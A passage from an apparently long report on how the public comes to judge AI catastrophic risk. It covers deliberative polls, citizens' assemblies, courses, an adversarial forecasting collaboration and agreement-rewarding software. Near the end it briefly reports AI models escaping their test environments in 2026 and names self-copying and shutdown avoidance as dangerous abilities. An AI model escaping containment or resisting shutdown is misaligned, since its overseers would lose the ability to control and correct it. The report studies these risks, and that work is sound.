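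The prevention paradox is therefore harder to resolve with AI. If governments imposed strict rules and no catastrophe followed, people could argue indefinitely over whether the rules had been necessary. A country with weaker rules would be a poor comparison, because it might use models that other countries' rules had made safer. A global catastrophe would also harm the countries with strict rules. Warnings of extinction can never be confirmed in hindsight, because anyone alive to look back on one will see that extinction hasn't happened.

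AI is also unusual in that some of the warnings come from the industry itself. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on the dangers of their products. People who have learned to distrust an industry's reassurances have no obvious rule for judging its warnings. Y2K offers some guidance here as well, because the consultants who gave warnings also sold repairs. Thomas admits that some of them exaggerated for profit, yet engineers found real faults. A commercial motive is therefore a reason to check a warning rather than reject it.

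### Which lessons carry over

The advice to **introduce the issue without party labels** holds up best, because following it doesn't require experts to agree. The HPV experiments support it, as does the Zika study, in which tying the virus to a political cause changed who worried about it. Criticizing the other side can also cause division. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that people began to divide along cultural lines over childhood vaccines after reading a message that linked doubts about vaccination to "anti-science" views on other subjects. A warning about AI that mocks accelerationists could have a similar effect.

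But campaigners can only partly follow this advice. The hepatitis B vaccine avoided politics because health boards already had the power to require it. Binding rules for AI would mostly need new laws, which politicians have to debate. President Trump has already called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Keeping politics out is also harder to justify for AI than for a tested vaccine, because slowing AI down would affect jobs, prices and national security, which voters are entitled to argue about.

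Merck's experience also suggests that funders should disclose their role. Its support for a conservative governor and a liberal-leaning group might have reassured both sides, but once the money was discovered, both recipients looked bought. Organisations that fund AI safety videos or attacks on AI safety groups run the same risk if they hide their funding.

The lesson to **use trusted local messengers** applies only partly to AI risk. Family doctors could reassure parents of every outlook about hepatitis B because doctors agreed. Suppose two communities each choose one expert at random to trust. The two experts will agree about 94% of the time if 97% of all experts hold the same view, but only 52% of the time if experts split 60 to 40. Communities that instead choose experts who share their values will probably hear even more divergent advice.

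Few local professionals know much about AI catastrophe. A pastor or family doctor can make a warning more credible but can't assess it, and the evidence changes so quickly that what they learned a year ago may be outdated. Local messengers are better suited to dangers they understand. A hospital's head of computer security, for instance, can explain how AI-assisted attacks threaten that hospital.

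Stating the expert consensus does not work as a message about the probability of extinction from AI, because AI researchers' estimates vary too widely. A campaigner would be wrong to say experts agree that AI will probably kill everyone, or that they agree it won't. Listeners who discovered the disagreement would have good reason to distrust the next message.

An honest version would report the spread of opinion, which would correct both people who think nobody in the field is worried and people who think everyone is. The climate experiments tested a message of near-unanimity, so they can't show how people would respond to a message about disagreement. If Kasperson and colleagues were right about the effect of expert disputes, such a message might increase alarm.

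## Trials of deliberation and structured learning

People who learn that experts disagree about AI catastrophe still have to decide what to think. Researchers have tried to help them with balanced briefings, courses, long arguments with people who disagree with them, and software that rewards agreement between camps. Judging these efforts requires a standard that doesn't assume which view of the risk is right.

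### What informed judgement could mean

In *Coming to Public Judgment* (1991), the pollster Daniel Yankelovich distinguished opinion, which can be whatever people happen to tell a pollster, from judgement, which they reach by working through an issue. To tell whether people had reached judgement, he looked beyond how many facts they knew and asked whether their view was stable, whether it fitted their other views, and whether they accepted its consequences.

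Trials on AI risk should probably also test whether people know the main arguments on each side and whether they can say what would change their mind. The second test matters because a fanatic could do very well on the others.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% could both meet this standard. The more worried person might want to pause AI development, accept that this would slow medical research, and say that ten years of powerful AI without a serious accident would halve their estimate. A voter who also says 40% but opposes any rule that would make chatbots more expensive hasn't yet confronted the trade-offs of that view.

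Confidence is a poor substitute for these tests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk rose from 17% to 28% after the hour-long Harvard event, but an hour is too short to show that a view is stable.

Agreement is a poor substitute too, since a group can agree by deferring to its loudest member. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at whether discussion changes who agrees with whom. Suppose four people rate a danger at 2, 3, 7 and 8 out of 10, and discussion adds one point to each rating. The average rises, but the same two people are still the most worried. If the ratings become 2, 7, 4 and 8 instead, the average barely changes, but the second and third people have switched sides.

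### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes how organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced reading, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if everyone had the time and information to consider the issue.

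In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people in four countries deliberated by video over a weekend, while 1,108 others only answered the surveys. Participants became more favourable to AI. In Spain, the share who thought its impact was positive rose from 65.8% to 74.6%. It rose by between 4 and 5 points in each of the other countries, to 54.4% in the United States, 61.0% in Germany and 81.7% in Brazil.

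Participants also became more aware that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, with agreement rising by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. They probably learned something, since they came to like the technology more while seeing its faults more clearly. But the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points, so some of the new enthusiasm may have come from trying the product.

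People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those willing only to fill in a survey. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people to find participants, and only 39% of those invited to the weekend came, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, whereas chance alone would produce about two such differences. Most of the gaps were small, but they make it harder to attribute later differences to the discussion. Drop-out can be a problem in other trials too. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that 271 of the 570 people in the Indian poll's treatment and control groups completed the final survey.

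Critics of such events often ask who writes the briefing materials. An advisory committee vetted Meta's and supplied many of the experts, which is a decent safeguard against false or slanted statements but does less to prevent a narrow agenda. The forum's twelve questions included whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether people should be free to have romances with them, but not whether companies should build more powerful models. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies this as a general limit of deliberative polls, because participants choose among options that someone else has set.

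Later polls on AI also had practical agendas. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners. Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a forum held a month earlier, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing.

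What people learn about AI may largely determine which way their views shift. In an experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, people became more supportive of using AI in decision processes after learning about concrete uses. The Harvard audience heard about extinction and became more worried. Both groups may have learned something true. A deliberative poll on catastrophic risk would therefore need a briefing that committed opponents, such as Nate Soares and Gary Marcus, both accepted as fair.

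A trial of deliberation on AI risk would also need a long follow-up. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* returned to participants in an earlier deliberation after a year to see whether their considered judgements influenced their votes in the US midterm elections. A similar follow-up on AI would be hard to interpret because so much happens in a year. A participant whose risk estimate doubled might have an unstable view or might be responding consistently to news. Researchers could tell these apart by asking everyone at the start what would change their mind, then checking whether it had happened.

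### Assemblies, and whether there is time for them

Citizens' assemblies also bring together randomly selected people, but ask them to write recommendations. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. In Snohomish County, Washington, another 40 people spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they worked for over 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

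A citizens' assembly seems slow for an urgent risk. Jacob Coxon's warning went from a post on X to a senator in about two days. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, accepts that an assembly can't diagnose a technical incident or run an emergency response. But it can decide in advance how much risk a society will bear and what officials may do in an emergency, and can judge afterwards whether officials stayed within those limits. For example, an assembly could agree now on when a government may order a company to shut down a model, so that officials could act within an hour in an emergency.

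That is a good answer for accidents that leave time for a review, but it is less help to someone who thinks the decisive mistake could come next year, before any assembly has met. The political theorist Hélène Landemore takes this worry seriously in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would prefer a global process lasting several years, but proposes starting with a consultation through the big companies' chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. People would then correct the draft in slower discussions.

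Landemore acknowledges that the chatbots aren't neutral and that a few companies would control them. This is a bigger problem for catastrophic risk than for most subjects, because one of the main questions is whether those companies should slow down, and they would be collecting, sorting and summarising the public's answers.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, instead call for a global assembly independent of companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but will stop if they expect others to stop. A credible assembly could help assure each side that the others will cooperate. But that assurance won't stop a company or government that would rather race whatever its rivals do.

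### Six weeks of learning about AI

Courses could reach more people than assemblies. In *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI*, Duan, Ma'rof and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 132 undergraduates at a university in northern China to three ways of learning about AI. One group took an online course with lectures and question sessions, a second held discussions with trained facilitators, and a third read and watched material on their own from a list the researchers supplied. Each student spent 12 to 18 hours learning over six weeks.

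The researchers measured attitudes to AI on a scale from 1 to 5 and defined polarisation as distance from the midpoint, 3. Students with attitude ratings of 1.5 and 4.5 therefore both have a polarisation score of 1.5.

| Way of learning | Change in polarisation after six weeks | Change two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Course | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Group discussion | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Self-directed research | +0.22 | +0.19 |

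The figures in the last column are also measured from the start of the study, so most of the change remained after two weeks. With 44 students in each group, the difference of 0.37 between the course and self-directed research is too large to be due to chance. The change in the discussion group is within the margin of error of about 0.08, although the paper reports it as significant.

It is less clear what changed, because distance from the midpoint measures how strong people's views are rather than how divided they are. A class where everyone is at 4 has no disagreement, but by this measure it is as polarised as a class split evenly between 2 and 4. A move towards the midpoint of 3 isn't necessarily an improvement either, since someone who studies AI carefully could have good reasons to end up enthusiastic or afraid.

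The paper also reports two different standard deviations for students' initial attitudes, 0.86 and 0.20. If the scores followed a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.86 would mean that the average student began about 0.69 from the midpoint and that the course reduced this distance by about a fifth. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the average student would have begun only 0.16 from the midpoint, and the course would have left almost everyone exactly neutral, which is hard to believe.

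The study also had no untreated group, so it can't show how attitudes would have changed if the students had done nothing. Duan and colleagues plausibly suggest that those who worked alone sought out material that confirmed their views. But the students' reading list was much milder than a feed on X, and the survey covered general attitudes to AI, not catastrophe. The study justifies little more than testing courses on AI risk in other places.

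### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

One trial addressed AI catastrophe directly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were all experts in relevant subjects, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

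Sceptics and worried participants hardly converged in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Both groups estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. In some cases, the sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4.

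Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also tried to say what would change their minds, by looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift their estimates the most. In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried person who starts at 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The two possible estimates have to average out to the current one:

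0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Anyone who expects the news to lower their estimate on average should lower it now.

Among the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, on average. Most of the disagreement lay further in the future or deeper in people's assumptions:

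- **Timing.** Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.
- **Starting points.** The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.
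- **Kinds of evidence.** The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI a 30% chance, and the worried group gave it 40%. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, which suggests that people can agree on much of AI policy while disagreeing about how likely catastrophe is.

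Many of these participants had informed judgement by the standard set out above, yet the two sides' median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. So a community that keeps disagreeing about AI isn't necessarily reasoning badly. But some group influence remained. For both sides, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence, but it couldn't rule out simple deference.

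The 22 participants can't represent everyone who argues about AI, especially since the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the worried experts. Small shifts in belief aren't unusual, though. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had worked with a rival reported that beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and 41% called it complicated.

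The collaboration also took place more than three years ago. In the summer of 2026, models escaped their test environments, which is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. Asking the same 22 people the same questions now would show whether they respond to evidence as they predicted.

### Software that rewards agreement between camps

Few forum members will spend 80 hours arguing with an opponent, so some designers try to change which posts people see. X's Community Notes lets volunteers write corrections to posts and shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In simplified form, the system explains each rating like this:

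Rating = broad appeal + slant × the rater's side

Suppose 80% of a forum's members are worried about AI (side = +1) and 20% aren't (side = −1). A jibe at accelerationists has a broad appeal of 0.1 and a slant of 0.8, while a correction to a misquoted survey has a broad appeal of 0.45 and a slant of 0.1. The jibe gets an average rating of 0.58 and the correction 0.51, so ordinary voting ranks the jibe higher. Ranking by broad appeal alone puts the correction well ahead.

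Such notes should work best for claims that people can check, such as what a survey of researchers found. A note can't settle whether AI will kill everyone by 2036. The software also has to infer from past ratings who disagrees with whom. If most of those ratings concern party politics, it may favor notes that both left and right approve of, and these could still be unfair to accelerationists or to the people they call doomers.

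Measured effects on hostility have been small so far, even in Stray and colleagues' trial, which included ranking that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties.

Tools for organised discussion have had clearer results, though on easier measures. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements summing up a group's views. Participants preferred its statements to human-written ones, though they could have done so without thinking any harder. The final statements still represented minority views.

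*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants reflected on their views with an AI's guidance before a group discussion. During the discussion, the gap between a group's most extreme members narrowed by 0.56 points after AI-guided reflection, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the other two conditions. The average direction of opinion change was the same in all three, which the researchers take as a sign that the AI wasn't steering people. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the AI pushed different people in opposite directions, the effects could cancel out in the average.

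Rewarding agreement can also hide the most useful disagreements. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a workshop in which volunteers from vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic-technology project, used disagreement to choose what to discuss. People first voted online on short statements using a tool called Polis, and participants then discussed the five statements that had divided voters most. A feed that ranked posts by cross-group approval would have ranked those five low. For AI risk, such a feed might rank "companies should test their models" above an argument about whether the tests can work, even though that argument is closer to what the two sides in the 2023 collaboration needed to discuss.

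Even a very good process reaches few people directly. Coxon's thread got about 112,000 views for every person who took part in Meta's forum. Simulated participants don't yet solve this problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that AI agents built from the records of people in a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. AI could help more real people to deliberate, but Weinberg argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such a process well. People who fear AI might also refuse to join a discussion run by an AI, and their absence would badly skew a debate about AI risk.

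People who did not take part in a deliberation would only hear what the participants concluded. That conclusion is also a message about risk, and reporters, campaigners and forum members would shorten it, reword it and argue over who funded the deliberation. A reader who trusts the process might take "forty ordinary people studied this and want stricter rules" as useful evidence without having studied the issue.
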